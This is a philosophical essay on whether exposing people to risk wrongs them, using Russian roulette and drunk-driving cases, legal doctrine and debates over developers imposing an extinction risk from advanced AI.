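To support the claim that such desires are derivative, Bowen imagines a woman who is indifferent to suffering some harm because she would be fully compensated for it, including for any anxiety. If she still desperately wanted to avoid a risk of that harm, people would find her desire puzzling. Perhaps a few people do have such a desire. But then Shooter would harm only a housemate who hated risk for its own sake, not one who merely wanted to stay alive. Even if that were true, it could not explain why the game was wrong, because playing it on either housemate was wrong.

 

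Zhou (2024) defends the preference view in *Undesirably risky affairs*, admitting that it is widely unpopular but arguing that unwanted risks can harm the people exposed to them. To answer Bowen, a defender would have to show either that people commonly value safety for its own sake or that frustrating a derivative desire can be bad for a person.

### Autonomy as part of wellbeing

Oberdiek's claim that risks take away safe options becomes a version of the risk-as-harm view if autonomy is part of wellbeing. Bowen tests this version with a case in which a woman, Chooser, can go through door A or door B, each leading to something worth having. A man has secretly locked door B. Chooser, who doesn't know this, goes through door A and gets what she wanted. If a good life has to include real choices between valuable options, the man made her life slightly worse.

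Not everyone accepts that premise. The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti holds that a choice is involuntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. Bowen points out that Chooser took door A because she liked it, so on a similar theory of autonomy her choice was autonomous despite the lock. And anyone who thinks wellbeing consists only of pleasure will deny that lost autonomy matters unless it reduces pleasure.

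A more serious objection is that some people have no autonomy to lose. Playing roulette on a baby, or on someone in the last stages of Alzheimer's, is as bad as playing it on Target, but it does not reduce their autonomy. Placani makes the same point about a person in a coma. A risk of human extinction falls on every infant, and it would be strange if developers who imposed that risk harmed parents but not their infants.

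The account also has trouble with Target herself. Shooter could have deprived her of every future choice but did not. Bowen extends the example of the doors so that Chooser, having gone through door A, must choose again between two further options. The locked door spoiled her first choice but not her second, which she makes freely even though she might never have had it. In the same way, Shooter may have spoiled Target's choice to go to sleep that night, but Target's later choices are as free as ever.

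### The insult of becoming a target

Placani argues that people have an interest in dignity, meaning an interest in being treated as moral equals, and that aiming to harm them sets this interest back at once. She doubts that lost options are what matters in such cases. If someone shoots at a woman and misses, the woman will mainly resent that someone had the audacity to try to kill her, not that she could no longer step safely to the left. In one of Placani's examples, a daughter takes aim at her mother from a distance and gives up only because a car blocks her view. Placani thinks the mother is already worse off, whether or not she ever finds out.

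The argument applies most clearly to people who impose a risk in order to cause harm. Placani contrasts them with the organizer of a drag race who puts obstacles on the track to make it more exciting and would be devastated if anyone got hurt. If Shooter plays for the thrill and hopes that the chamber is empty, she resembles the organizer more than the daughter. AI developers are even less like the daughter, because they don't want the risk. Placani allows that reckless and negligent risks may also damage dignity, but she does not work out which ones do.

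Bowen objects that the argument gets the explanation backwards. Shooter's act was disrespectful because she had a duty to Target not to do it, so the disrespect cannot explain the duty. The argument also implies that the risk of a falling tree harms a walker only if somebody is responsible for the risk, although the tree would hurt just as much either way.

Rowe argues that the insult does not depend on the risk. If the daughter's gun had held only blanks but she had believed they were bullets, she would have insulted her mother just as much without putting her in danger. So Placani has shown at most that a wrongful attempt can harm a person, not that a risk can.

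### How much harm would a risk do?

Bowen's general argument applies whatever the harm of being put at risk is supposed to be. Suppose that someone exposes one victim to a 50% chance of an electric shock and another to a 25% chance of the same shock, and both get the shock. If risks are harms, bigger risks are presumably bigger harms. On this view, the first victim has suffered more harm in total, because she suffered the same shock plus a larger risk. But it seems obvious that they have suffered equally. The result is even odder for natural events, since nobody thinks that lightning harms a person more if she was more likely to be struck.

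Finkelstein replies that when the shock comes, it absorbs the harm of the risk, so that only the shock counts. Placani agrees, comparing the risk to a seed that becomes part of the plant. Bowen gives the shock a harm of 100 and, to keep things simple, measures the harm of a risk by multiplying 100 by the probability:

| | First victim | Second victim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the shock | 50% | 25% |
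| Harm if the shock never comes | 50 | 25 |
| Harm if it comes, without absorption | 150 | 125 |
| Harm if it comes, with absorption | 100 | 100 |
| Difference the shock makes, with absorption | 50 | 75 |

Absorption makes the totals equal, but it means that the same shock makes a bigger difference to the second victim merely because it was less likely (see the last row). Bowen finds this implausible and also asks why the harm of having been at risk should persist only in people who escape.

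The unequal differences are not absurd in themselves. A thief who takes all the money a man has left takes less if the man has already lost half his savings. But the money he lost earlier is part of his total loss, while it is hard to see how having been likely to get a shock is part of getting one. A defender of the preference view could explain the absorption by saying that people mind the risk only because they mind the shock. But that would concede that the desire to avoid risk is derivative, which is Bowen's reason for thinking that frustrating it does no harm.

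This measure gives awkward results even when nothing goes wrong. If Target has 42 years left to live, a one-in-six chance of death would harm her as much as losing seven years of life, even though she goes on to live all 42. Likewise, a 10% chance of human extinction would do as much harm as 800 million deaths, even if the danger passed and everyone died of old age. A defender could count the harm as much smaller, but it would then be too slight to explain why imposing such risks is so wrong.

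### Can a probability touch anyone's interests?

Rowe asks how a risk could set back an interest at all. In his example, Beth points a revolver at a stranger, Adam. She reasonably believes that it holds one bullet, but she has loaded a blank. Given her evidence, there is a one-in-six chance of killing Adam, but he would be unhurt even if the gun went off. The risk exists only in Beth's estimate, and Rowe argues that one person's estimate can't set back another person's interests. Mistakenly believing that there is a trap on a path doesn't make the path unsafe, as a real trap would.

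This argument matters because, as discussed in the first section, those who think Shooter wronged Target probably have evidence-relative or belief-relative risk in mind. If such risks do no harm, something other than harm must make imposing them wrong. Maheshwari concludes this because it can clearly be wrong to impose an evidence-relative risk even when the objective risk is zero.

Rowe thinks objective risks are not harms either. In his example, Beth has a lottery machine with twenty balls, wired to a gun that will shoot Adam if ball 13 comes out. Adam is at no risk before she switches it on, and no uncertainty remains once a ball has come out, so if the risk harms him, it must do so while the balls are tumbling. But suppose a perfect predictor knows that ball 13 will not come out. A guardian who knew of the prediction and cared only about Adam's interests would pay nothing to stop the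 machine, whereas stopping it would be worth something if the risk itself were harming Adam.

Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that Rowe has the wrong idea of objective risk. Stefánsson defines it as the degree of belief an ideal reasoner would have if she knew as much about the relevant facts as anyone could. Risk in this sense depends on facts outside anyone's mind, as temperature does. Heat can make running unsafe for someone whether or not she has seen a thermometer, and an undetected heart condition could set back her interest in safety in the same way. In the lottery machine case, if perfect prediction is possible, the ideal reasoner would make the same prediction, so Adam was never at risk.

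The reply is consistent, but it defends the claim that pure risks harm people partly by counting fewer cases as pure risks. The ideal reasoner would presumably have known that Shooter's round was in another chamber, in which case pulling the trigger put Target at no objective risk and did not harm her.

Similarly, whether a finished AI system would act against people might already depend on facts about its workings that an ideal reasoner would know, even if its developers do not. If those facts make it safe, releasing it would harm nobody in Stefánsson's sense, even if its developers were reckless given the evidence they had.

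### What follows if risk is not a harm

Without the risk-as-harm view, harm cannot explain why Target's right against the game is so strong, or why a third housemate may use serious force to protect her. Bowen adds that if Shooter has not made herself liable to defensive force, she keeps her right against it. Since people may usually defend their rights, Shooter might then be permitted to fight back against a housemate who tried to stop her, which is hard to believe.

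Bowen claims only that moral theory would be easier if risk were a harm, and sketches another way to explain Target's right. It draws on Timothy Williamson's comparison of a ball at the bottom of a hole with one balanced on the tip of a cone. Neither has fallen, but the second could easily fall. Bowen suggests that people have rights against others making their wellbeing unsafe in this way. Target has a right that Shooter not play only if playing leaves her worse off in at least one possible world that could easily have been the actual one, and her loss there is serious enough to put Shooter under a duty. In one such world, the round is under the hammer and Target dies.

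On this proposal, the strength of her right can depend on what she would lose in that world, namely her life. A theory of defensive force could use the same measure. The condition doesn't include probability, though, so the proposal needs something more to explain why playing with five rounds is worse than playing with one. Still, it shows that one can reject the risk-as-harm view and keep the completed-wrong view.

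### Fear as a harm of AI risk

The philosopher Stephen John has suggested that risk harms people by undermining their ability to make reasonable plans. Bowen answers that to plan well, a person needs only to believe she is safe. Target believed she was safe, so her plans for the following week were unaffected. But many people have heard that AI might kill them, and some of them believe it, so Bowen's answer does not cover them.

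Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, rejects the preference-based and autonomy-based versions of the claim that exposure to a risk is in itself a loss of wellbeing. She accepts a separate claim, that a risk can have harmful effects, such as psychological distress, even if the risked harm never occurs. She thinks these effects can make it wrong to impose a risk, but only in a narrow range of cases.

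AI risk is probably one of those cases for some people. Someone who takes Hubinger's estimate seriously may sleep badly, decide against having children or stop saving for a pension. Even if the catastrophe never comes, she will have lost sleep and may be childless or poor in old age, which are harms on any ordinary account.

The fear that a risk causes depends on who knows about the risk. If one neighbour has read Coxon's posts and lies awake, while another has never heard of them, both face the same chance of extinction, but only the first is suffering from it now. A false alarm could frighten people just as badly. If fear were the only present harm, developers could prevent it by keeping their estimates secret, which would leave everyone in as much danger and less able to object.

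It also matters who is responsible for the fear. If Shooter confesses at breakfast, the confession makes Target afraid, but it would be perverse to blame the confession and not the game. By the same reasoning, if the danger from AI is real, the developers, not the people who warn about it, bear much of the responsibility for reasonable fear of it. If a warning greatly exaggerates the evidence, whoever gave it bears more of the responsibility.

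Even so, distress is a poor measure of what is wrong with imposing a risk of death. A right not to be frightened is much weaker than a right not to be killed, and a neighbour who is not distressed by a 10% chance of death has as strong an objection to it as one who is.

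## The view that only harm that happens wrongs anyone

Suppose a man lights a bonfire too close to his neighbour's shed, and the shed does not catch fire because the wind happens to blow the other way. The neighbour may be angry, but it is not obvious that he has done anything to her, and on the harm-based view he hasn't. She has a right that he not burn down her shed, and he did not burn it down. He was careless, and people may think worse of him for it, but he would have wronged her only if the shed had caught fire.

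Target has a right that others not kill or injure her, which Shooter did not violate, though only by luck. The harm-based view needs just this one right, which nearly everyone accepts. The completed-wrong view adds a second right, against risk, and then has to limit it so that it doesn't forbid people to make toast, which carries a small risk of fire. The harm-based view avoids this problem because someone who makes toast wrongs the neighbours only if the building burns down.

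### A claim against harm, but perhaps not against risk

In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) defends a strict form of the right not to be harmed. In one example, a man comes home at nine, as he always does, and flips the light switch in his hallway. Through a series of coincidences nobody could have predicted, this sends a flash of lightning into the house next door and badly burns his neighbour. Thomson thinks he infringed the neighbour's claim against him, even though he was not at fault. If onlookers had known what was about to happen, she argues, it would have been weird for them to tell him that flipping the switch would violate the neighbour's rights only if they warned him first.

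So a person can wrong someone without being at fault, which leaves the question of whether a person can be at fault, as Shooter was, without wronging anyone. Thomson considers the Risk Thesis, which McCarthy later defended, and admits that it would greatly help moral theory if it were true. Her doubts come from a case in which a man clearing his land throws a log into the road, and a woman who walks to work that way sees it in time. If every risk infringes a claim, the man also infringed the claim of someone who was in Hong Kong that day, since that person might have changed plans, flown in and tripped. If only high risks infringe claims, we need to say how high. It is also unclear which harm we should measure the risk of, since the walker might have bruised herself, broken an arm or broken her neck.

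Thomson concludes that we can explain why Russian roulette is wrong without supposing that the victim has a claim against it. On her account, it is wrong because the player imposes a high risk of harm without justification. This shows at most that the explanation doesn't need a claim against risk. Her doubts also apply better to the log case than to roulette, as she partly admits, because roulette threatens one known person with one known harm. The risk of human extinction from AI is like roulette in this respect, because the harm is death and everyone is at risk, including the person in Hong Kong.

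Her explanation also leaves out why Shooter should apologize to Target in particular. If Target found out about the game, she would expect Shooter to apologize to her, and an apology to the people next door would not replace it. This is hard to explain if Shooter's act was wrong but breached no duty to Target.

### Culpability without wrongdoing

Hurd and Moore (2002), in *Negligence in the Air*, go further than Thomson. She thinks that the roulette player acts wrongly, while they hold that taking an unreasonable risk is not wrongdoing at all unless harm follows. It makes the person culpable, meaning that he deserves blame, but people's rights are "only against risks that materialize". (They count a victim's fear as a harm, so a risk that the victim knows about may wrong her for that reason.)

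One of Hurd and Moore's arguments relies on earlier work by Hurd. The duty not to kill is categorical, which means that good consequences do not excuse breaking it. A developer may not kill a builder to get a tower block finished, but he may put up the tower block knowing that a builder might fall. Similarly, a government may raise the speed limit knowing that more people might die. If the duty forbade risking death, people could break it whenever the benefits were large enough, so it would not be categorical. Hurd and Moore infer that the duty forbids killing rather than risking death.

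The inference seems right, but it shows only that the duty not to kill differs from any duty not to risk killing. People could have both duties, and large benefits could override the second, as they override McCarthy's right against risk. Hurd and Moore themselves allow that the duties behind negligence law may not be categorical.

Hurd and Moore also argue that a risk exists only relative to what somebody knows. Rowe uses a similar point to argue that risks are not harms, while Hurd and Moore use it to argue that imposing them is not a wrong. The chamber was already empty, so "one in six" described Shooter's ignorance and not anything that happened to Target. They write that to hit someone with a risk is "to hit the other with nothing at all". Not knowing enough, or ignoring what one knows, is a failing in the agent, and they think such failings affect blame but not anyone's rights.

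This is a good argument against treating risk as something that reaches the victim. But a duty to someone can be about how one acts on one's own information. Suppose a man promises two parents that he will drive their daughter home carefully, then drives at twice the speed limit while reading his messages. She arrives unhurt and notices nothing. He has still broken his promise to her parents, even though he promised only not to take risks. Shooter made Target no promise, but the example shows that a duty not to take risks can be owed to someone. The fact that risk depends on information therefore can't rule out that Shooter owes Target such a duty.

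Hurd and Moore have a better answer to the common worry that, if only harm wrongs anyone, an act could be innocent for years and then become wrong. If a company releases an AI system that kills everyone ten years later, they think the release was wrong from the start, because it was already true on the day of the release that it would cause those deaths. They also think that a duty not to cause harm is no harder to follow than a duty not to take unreasonable risks, because a person who wants to comply with either has to estimate how likely the act is to hurt someone.

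Keeping risk out of the theory of wrongdoing altogether is harder. Simons (2015), in *Reluctant Pluralist*, finds that Moore treated negligence mainly as a kind of culpability in 1984, but in a later book seemed to analyse it as wrongdoing, by weighing the harms an action risks against its benefits. Simons thinks probabilities help determine what people may do, and not merely how much to blame them. If the police arrest a man on good evidence and he turns out to be innocent, Simons would say that in one important sense they committed no wrong, because one purpose of calling acts permissible is to guide people who must act before they know all the facts.

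### Harming someone through a wrongful act

Many people will find it hard to believe that the man with the light switch wronged his neighbour. Slavny (2025), in *Relational Fault and Unforeseeable Victims*, suggests a condition that does not imply that he did, namely that a person wrongs someone if he harms them through a wrongful act. In Slavny's examples, Ali sets off an explosion in a quarry without putting up a fence. In one version, nobody ever goes there, but a freak storm blows in a paraglider, Cat, from miles away, and the explosion injures Cat. Slavny thinks Ali does not wrong Cat, who has simply been unlucky. In another version, hikers often walk through the quarry. One of them, Bea, happens to escape the explosion, but the same storm blows in Cat, who is injured.

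Slavny argues that in the second version Ali does wrong Cat. Ali should have put up a fence for the hikers, and if he had, he would not have hurt Cat. Ali's friends could fairly console him after the first accident by saying that he did nothing wrong, but not after the second, when he ought to feel guilty towards Cat.

Slavny's example does not establish the harm-based view, even though Cat's injury is essential to this wrong. He offers his condition as only one way of wronging people, and he also believes that imposing a pure risk can be wrong. He counts two wrongs in the second quarry, one to Cat and one to Bea. A harm-based theorist could accept the first and deny the second. That position is consistent but rather strange, because Cat, whom nobody could have expected, would have a complaint against Ali, while Bea, for whose sake he should have built the fence, would have none.

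### Is risking just harming seen earlier?

Fried (2012) argues in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* that risking and harming are "identical conduct viewed from an ex ante and ex post perspective", that is, from before and after the event. She thinks much of this debate rests on a mistake, because philosophers treat them as two kinds of conduct. If a man speeds through a town and kills a pedestrian, people who saw him coming would say he was risking her life, and people who arrived later would say he killed her, but both groups would be describing the same drive.

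Fried's conclusions are awkward for the harm-based view. She argues that a rule about how to act has to rely on information people have when they act, so it must be about expected results, not actual ones. If nobody could condemn an act until its results were known, the judgment would always come too late to stop it, and people whose rights were violated could at best get compensation. Fried finds this ironic because the theorists she criticizes take rights so seriously, and the best way to respect a right is not to violate it.

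Her argument also creates a problem for many defenders of the completed-wrong view. If risking a death is just killing viewed in advance, there is no separate wrong of risking to explain, and Fried describes the literature on it as an attempt to solve "a nonexistent problem". This threatens the independent accounts but not the derived ones, which already trace the wrong of risking to the wrong of harming. But Fried also doubts that individual rights help to decide which risks are permissible. She thinks the rules philosophers propose either give no answer or turn out to weigh total costs against total benefits, so a right against risk adds little.

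Neither side has to accept all of this. When Shooter's gun does not fire, there is no killing for her act to be identical to. Fried's argument shows that lucky and unlucky players act equally impermissibly, but not that they do the same thing to their victims. Hurd and Moore can agree that people should judge conduct in advance, since they think reckless people are culpable whatever happens. But Fried's argument does undermine the harm-based view as a guide to which risks to take. She allows that a "duty not to injure" could be a coherent rule about who has to compensate whom afterwards, and the harm-based view is more plausible as a claim about compensation.

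### Two reckless drivers, one death

We can compare the two views in cases where equally reckless people have different luck. Nautilus' *How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments* describes two drivers who are equally skilled and equally drunk. One kills a pedestrian, while the other gets home safely because nobody was in the way. In polls, ninety percent of people say luck shouldn't matter morally, yet it clearly affects how much they blame someone in particular cases. Philosophers call this conflict the problem of moral luck.

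On the harm-based view, the drivers are equally culpable, but only the first wronged somebody. This would explain why people disagree about whether luck matters. Those who say it doesn't are thinking about culpability, while those who feel that the first driver did something worse are thinking about the victim.

Moore believes that luck affects blame as well. His favourite argument is that people feel guiltier when they cause a harm than when they only risk it, and that they feel guiltier because they are guiltier. Gardner (2012), in *Wrongdoing by Results*, agrees with Moore that results matter to whether an act is wrong, but thinks this argument is circular, because the feeling supports the conclusion only if it is appropriate, which is what Moore needs to prove. Gardner points out that someone raised in a prejudiced place may feel uneasy at seeing two men embrace while knowing nothing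 is wrong with it. Talbert (2024), in *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes*, denies that blame depends on what a person causes. The harm-based view is compatible with either position, since it concerns whom the drivers wronged and not how much to blame them.

Gardner has another argument that helps the harm-based view more. If people had no moral reason to bring about results, he argues, they would have no moral reason to try to bring them about. Trying not to hit pedestrians would have little point if it did not matter whether one hit them. This suggests a reply to the objection that Shooter could hardly have had a duty to be lucky. Keeping a duty not to kill does depend partly on luck, but so does nearly everything people do. Gardner credits the philosopher Thomas Nagel with the related point that if morality covered only what people fully control, it would cover nothing.

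However, defenders of the completed-wrong view can accept that results matter. They can say the first driver wronged the pedestrian by endangering her and wronged her much more seriously by killing her. Comparing Riley with this driver therefore does not settle whether Riley wronged the people on the pavement.

Hurd and Moore argue against the completed-wrong view using a proposal they attribute to the philosopher David Lewis. They suggest that if the wrong consists in imposing a risk, the fitting punishment is another risk. Someone who imposed a one-in-six chance of death would enter a lottery with a corresponding chance of punishment, and would count as punished even if he won and walked free. They think this is absurd, and it may be, but it doesn't follow from the completed-wrong view. A punishment doesn't have to resemble the wrong, as when a court sends a burglar to prison.

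Suppose two companies release equally dangerous AI systems with equally poor safeguards. One system kills a million people, and the other happens to harm nobody. On the harm-based view, the second company has wronged nobody, so the people it endangered have nothing to forgive. Its directors ought still to be ashamed, and regulators may want to close it down.

Lewinsohn (2024), in *'I didn't know it was you'*, distinguishes being wronged from being "properly aggrieved", which may explain why this seems partly right. To be properly aggrieved is to have a special standing to demand an apology or repair, to forgive, or to resent what happened. The second company's lucky survivors have no injuries to repair, and repair is one of the main things victims usually ask for. But the company may still have breached an obligation to them. If so, the harm-based view is appealing partly because people mistake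 the absence of a loss for the absence of a wrong.

### When nobody survives to complain

If AI killed everyone, the harm-based view would imply that the people responsible had wronged everyone alive. But nobody could know beforehand that they would be a victim, and no victim would survive to resent the wrong, demand an apology or sue.

This does not show that extinction would wrong no one. A murdered man can't complain either, and murder is the standard example of a wrong. But his family, the police and the courts can usually respond on his behalf, and that prospect deters some murderers. Most societies rely on similar deterrence for ordinary risks. They let people drive and run factories, but make them pay if they carelessly hurt someone. A company whose carelessness caused extinction would never have to pay, so the threat of having to pay could not make it more careful.

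The harm-based theorist therefore has to explain why people may act before the harm occurs. The natural reply is that the prospect of a wrong can justify preventing it. Someone who sees a thief reaching for a purse may grab the thief's hand before he has stolen anything. When Shooter raises the revolver, there is a one-in-six chance that she will violate Target's right to life, which seems reason enough for the third housemate to stop her.

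On how sure the housemate has to be, Fried quotes an earlier essay in which Thomson says that a person may break someone's arm to protect her rights only if she "knows" that he will otherwise infringe them. This requirement is too strict if the only right at stake is a right against harm. Before Shooter fires, there is a five in six chance that she will not kill Target. Nobody could know that she will, so even Target would not be permitted to resist. The amount of permissible force should instead depend on how probable and how grave the prospective wrong is. If the chance of extinction is more than 10%, as Hubinger estimates, the prospective wrong would then be a strong reason to intervene, however one counts wrongs that may never occur.

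Even so, the explanation is more complicated than on the completed-wrong view. On a harm-based view, if the chamber was empty, the housemate broke the arm of someone who was not about to wrong anybody. To justify this, a harm-based theorist can appeal to the housemate's evidence and to Shooter's culpability, since if someone has to suffer for the mistake, it should be the person who chose to play. That seems like a fair answer. On the completed-wrong view, the housemate made no mistake, because pulling the trigger would have wronged Target whether or not the chamber was empty.

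### Where the law waits for harm

Different parts of the law have different rules on when a person can complain about a risk. Negligence law, which lets people sue for the results of others' carelessness, requires actual damage. Adar and Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, discuss the case of Michael Buckley, a pipe fitter whose employer, a railway company, negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. He had no symptoms, but he sued over his fear of cancer and the cost of medical check-ups. The US Supreme Court rejected both claims in 1997. In 2008 the Supreme Court of Oregon likewise dismissed a smoker's claim against a tobacco company for raising her risk of lung cancer, holding that the threat of future harm was not enough.

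Adar and Perry want to abolish this requirement. They argue that it makes negligence law incoherent, because a person breaches the duty of care by acting carelessly, whether or not anyone gets hurt. They also consider it unfair, because exposing someone to an unreasonable risk wrongs her even if no injury follows, yet the law gives her no remedy unless she is injured. And they think it is inefficient to wait for an injury when courts could act earlier. Under their proposal, a worker like Buckley could ask a court to stop the exposure or to award damages based on the risk.

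The US Supreme Court moved in the other direction in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). The credit agency TransUnion had marked thousands of people in its files as possible matches for names on a government list that includes terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent businesses reports with this misleading information about 1,853 of the people in the suit, but not about the other 6,332. The court held that those 6,332 could not sue for damages in federal court over the errors in their files, because a risk of future harm that had not materialized was not a concrete enough injury. The majority compared them to a woman who drives home safely ahead of a dangerously swerving car, and who would normally celebrate rather than sue. But the court accepted that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk could justify an order to prevent the harm. In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the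 violation of a person's own legal right had traditionally been enough to bring a case.

These rules fit the harm-based view, but they are weak evidence for it. Fried argues that negligence claims require harm because people usually want compensation, not because of what their rights are. By the time a victim learns of a risk, it is often too late to ask for anything else. Slavny adds that lawmakers have good reasons not to make people liable for every wrong they commit, such as keeping liability predictable and not too burdensome. Even when harm does occur, negligence law does not always track blame. Hurd (2016), in *The Innocence of Negligence*, argues that theorists who want tort law to redress culpable wrongs should either demand real tests of culpability or defend making people pay for losses they caused innocently.

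### Where the law does not wait

Criminal courts can convict a drunk driver who gets home safely. Many American states also have an offence of reckless endangerment, which covers recklessly putting another person in danger of death or serious injury, even if no one is hurt. Regulators inspect buildings and refuse to approve unsafe drugs before anyone has died. Fried takes such rules to show that conduct need not cause harm to be condemned.

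Laws against drunk driving do not show that a drunk driver who harms no one has wronged anyone. Hurd and Moore say that when the state punishes someone merely for taking a risk, it is punishing culpability. A parliament can also ban a dangerous activity to save lives, without supposing that everyone who does it violates someone's rights.

Human rights law challenges the harm-based view more directly, because the right to life belongs to particular people. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main international treaty on civil and political rights, says in its General Comment 36 that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and that failing to do so can breach the right to life even if nobody dies. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) quote this passage in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* to argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because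 it might cause human extinction.

Their argument combines the right to life with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. They cite a complaint against Australia in which the committee considered threats to life from rising seas ten to fifteen years away, and European judgments that required states to protect people living near dangerous sites such as reservoirs. They infer that a state can be obliged to act on a threat that is both uncertain and distant. On their view, a state would have to assess the dangers of AI and set up licensing and supervision that covered private companies.

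The General Comment endorses precaution for environmental damage and climate change, and the extension to AI is their own. The Comment's interpretations carry weight with courts but do not bind them. In cases about threats to particular individuals, the European Court of Human Rights has asked for "a real and immediate risk", which would be harder to prove for a superintelligence that nobody has built. Still, the argument from climate change is reasonable, because the committee was concerned with grave threats to life, whatever their source.

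If Druzin and colleagues are right, a state that ignored the danger could violate its people's right to life before any of them had died. That would be a counterexample to Hurd and Moore's claim that the law cannot make imposing a risk a violation of someone's rights, unless they can explain the state's duty to protect people otherwise. But it wouldn't show that AI developers morally wrong the people they endanger. The legal duty belongs to states, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that human rights law does not yet bind companies directly. A government may also owe its citizens protection from things that wrong nobody, such as floods and epidemics.

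Druzin and colleagues think that developers who go ahead despite a grave risk should bear heightened responsibility, and that states should investigate and prosecute those responsible if an AI system kills people. They concede that the point may be moot if the system ends humanity, since no prosecutors would be left. A state could meet its duty to prevent extinction, and others could hold it to that duty, only before extinction happened.

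## Whether building dangerous AI meets the conditions for a wrong

A surgeon who operates on a dying man may have a one-in-six chance of killing him and still do nothing wrong. Shooter took the same chance with Target, but the surgeon's patient agreed to the operation and stood to gain from it, and the surgeon prepared with care. Even if people can wrong others merely by putting them at risk, AI developers might try to justify doing so by arguing that the risk is small, that the people at risk have accepted it or will benefit, or that the developers are taking as much care as anyone could ask. These arguments also matter on the harm-based view, because they affect how culpable the developers are before anyone gets hurt.

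### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine riding in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship, and the driver, annoyed at the delay, asks, "Shall we try and jump it?" Jumping would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström thinks anyone sane would decline. For a passenger with forty years left to live, a 1% chance of death means an expected loss of almost five months of life, far more than the five minutes saved.

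Writing in August 2025, Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then about to release the model GPT-5. In both cases the possible loss is many orders of magnitude greater than the benefit. Häggström also sees three differences, and thinks each gives Altman more reason than the driver to hold back. The passenger knows the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger from a new AI model. The stakes are much higher for AI, both in the good it might do and in the eight billion lives it might end. And the driver asks his passengers, while Altman has asked very few people or none.

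He is probably right about the missing estimate and the missing permission. The higher stakes support his argument less clearly, because the potential benefits are higher too. A slightly better chatbot might be comparable to five minutes saved, but a cure for most diseases would not be. So the strength of his argument depends a lot on whether developers have to justify a single product or the whole effort to build advanced AI.

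### Eight thousand expected deaths

Häggström does not demand zero risk. He would not object if the driver proposed a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing them, which is far lower than the risk of crossing a street. Even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. The limit must be above 10⁻³⁰, and he considers one in a million. If GPT-5 had that chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would again be 8,000.

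Häggström calls the 8,000 expected deaths "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he doubts that the calculation proves the release wrong, because it multiplies a very small probability by a very large loss. Blaise Pascal used the same kind of reasoning to argue that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. Many decision theorists distrust such arguments because describing a large enough prize or disaster can make a negligible probability outweigh everything else. Häggström gives the 8,000 deaths very serious weight, but he won't say that they make the release wrong whatever its benefits, or how large the benefits would have to be to justify it.

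The figure can mislead in another way. A medicine that kills one user in a million would kill about 8,000 people if everyone on Earth took it. An AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would almost certainly kill nobody. The expected number of deaths is the same, but the two risks may not be equally bad.

Some philosophers also count future generations, which makes the expected loss larger. Nick Bostrom has estimated, on conservative assumptions, that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction then means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. Some of Bostrom's other estimates, which allow for space colonization or for minds running on computers, are so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ risk means an expected loss of trillions of lives. Anyone who took these estimates literally would be unable to take everyday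 risks such as crossing a street. Häggström has some sympathy for this reasoning but has come to consider it an impractical detour. If AI may kill the reader and the reader's family by 2030, he sees no need to argue about people a million years from now.

That seems right, and the doubts about tiny probabilities hardly matter if the risk is anywhere near Hubinger's and Hinton's 10%.

### A 2% limit, and how risks add up

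The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept for continued AI development. Häggström reports that Aaronson put his own at 2%, twice the risk in the taxi. Aaronson's reason is that many other things threaten to wipe people out, and AI might save people from them.

This is a better kind of reason than saving time, because the benefit is greater safety for the same people. Suppose that humanity has a 10% chance of dying out from other causes, and that AI would halve it. If AI itself added a 2% risk, the total would fall to about 7%, and everyone would be safer. But if AI added a 10% risk, the total would rise to more than 14%. Aaronson's argument therefore works only if the other dangers are large and AI is good at reducing them.

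Without giving an exact value, Häggström places his own parameter far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages. He accepts that others may dispute this, but thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model.

He also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to one release at a time. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If every release has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through *n* releases safely is 0.98 to the power *n*:

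| Number of releases | Chance of a catastrophe by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 34 | 49.7% |
| 35 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 87% |

The chance passes 50% at the 35th release. Five companies that each released three models a year would reach that number in less than two and a half years. To keep the combined risk of 35 releases to 2%, each release could have a risk of no more than about one in 1,700.

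The releases may not be independent. If all the companies use similar methods to control their models, most of the outcomes could depend on whether those methods work, which is unknown. Several safe releases would then be evidence that the next one will be safe, and the total risk would be lower than in the table. But later models are more capable, so the risk from each release may well rise.

Aaronson's own definition avoids the problem because his 2% covers continued AI development as a whole. But then no company can use up the 2% by itself. Someone would have to divide it among the companies, which no single company can do.

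### Asking eight billion people

A Faust parameter is a matter of individual judgement, so it suits decisions about one's own life better than decisions about everyone's. For example, a climber may accept a 2% chance of dying on a mountain, but she may not impose that risk on strangers by carrying them up while they sleep.

Doctors ask for informed consent, which a patient can refuse for any reason. Häggström takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson a dilemma about extending that rule to large projects. If everyone at risk has a veto, somebody will always refuse and stop the project. Such a rule would have prevented most of the technical progress that has made people richer. But any weaker rule leaves some people unable to opt out, and Hansson thinks it would then be inappropriate to speak of informed consent.

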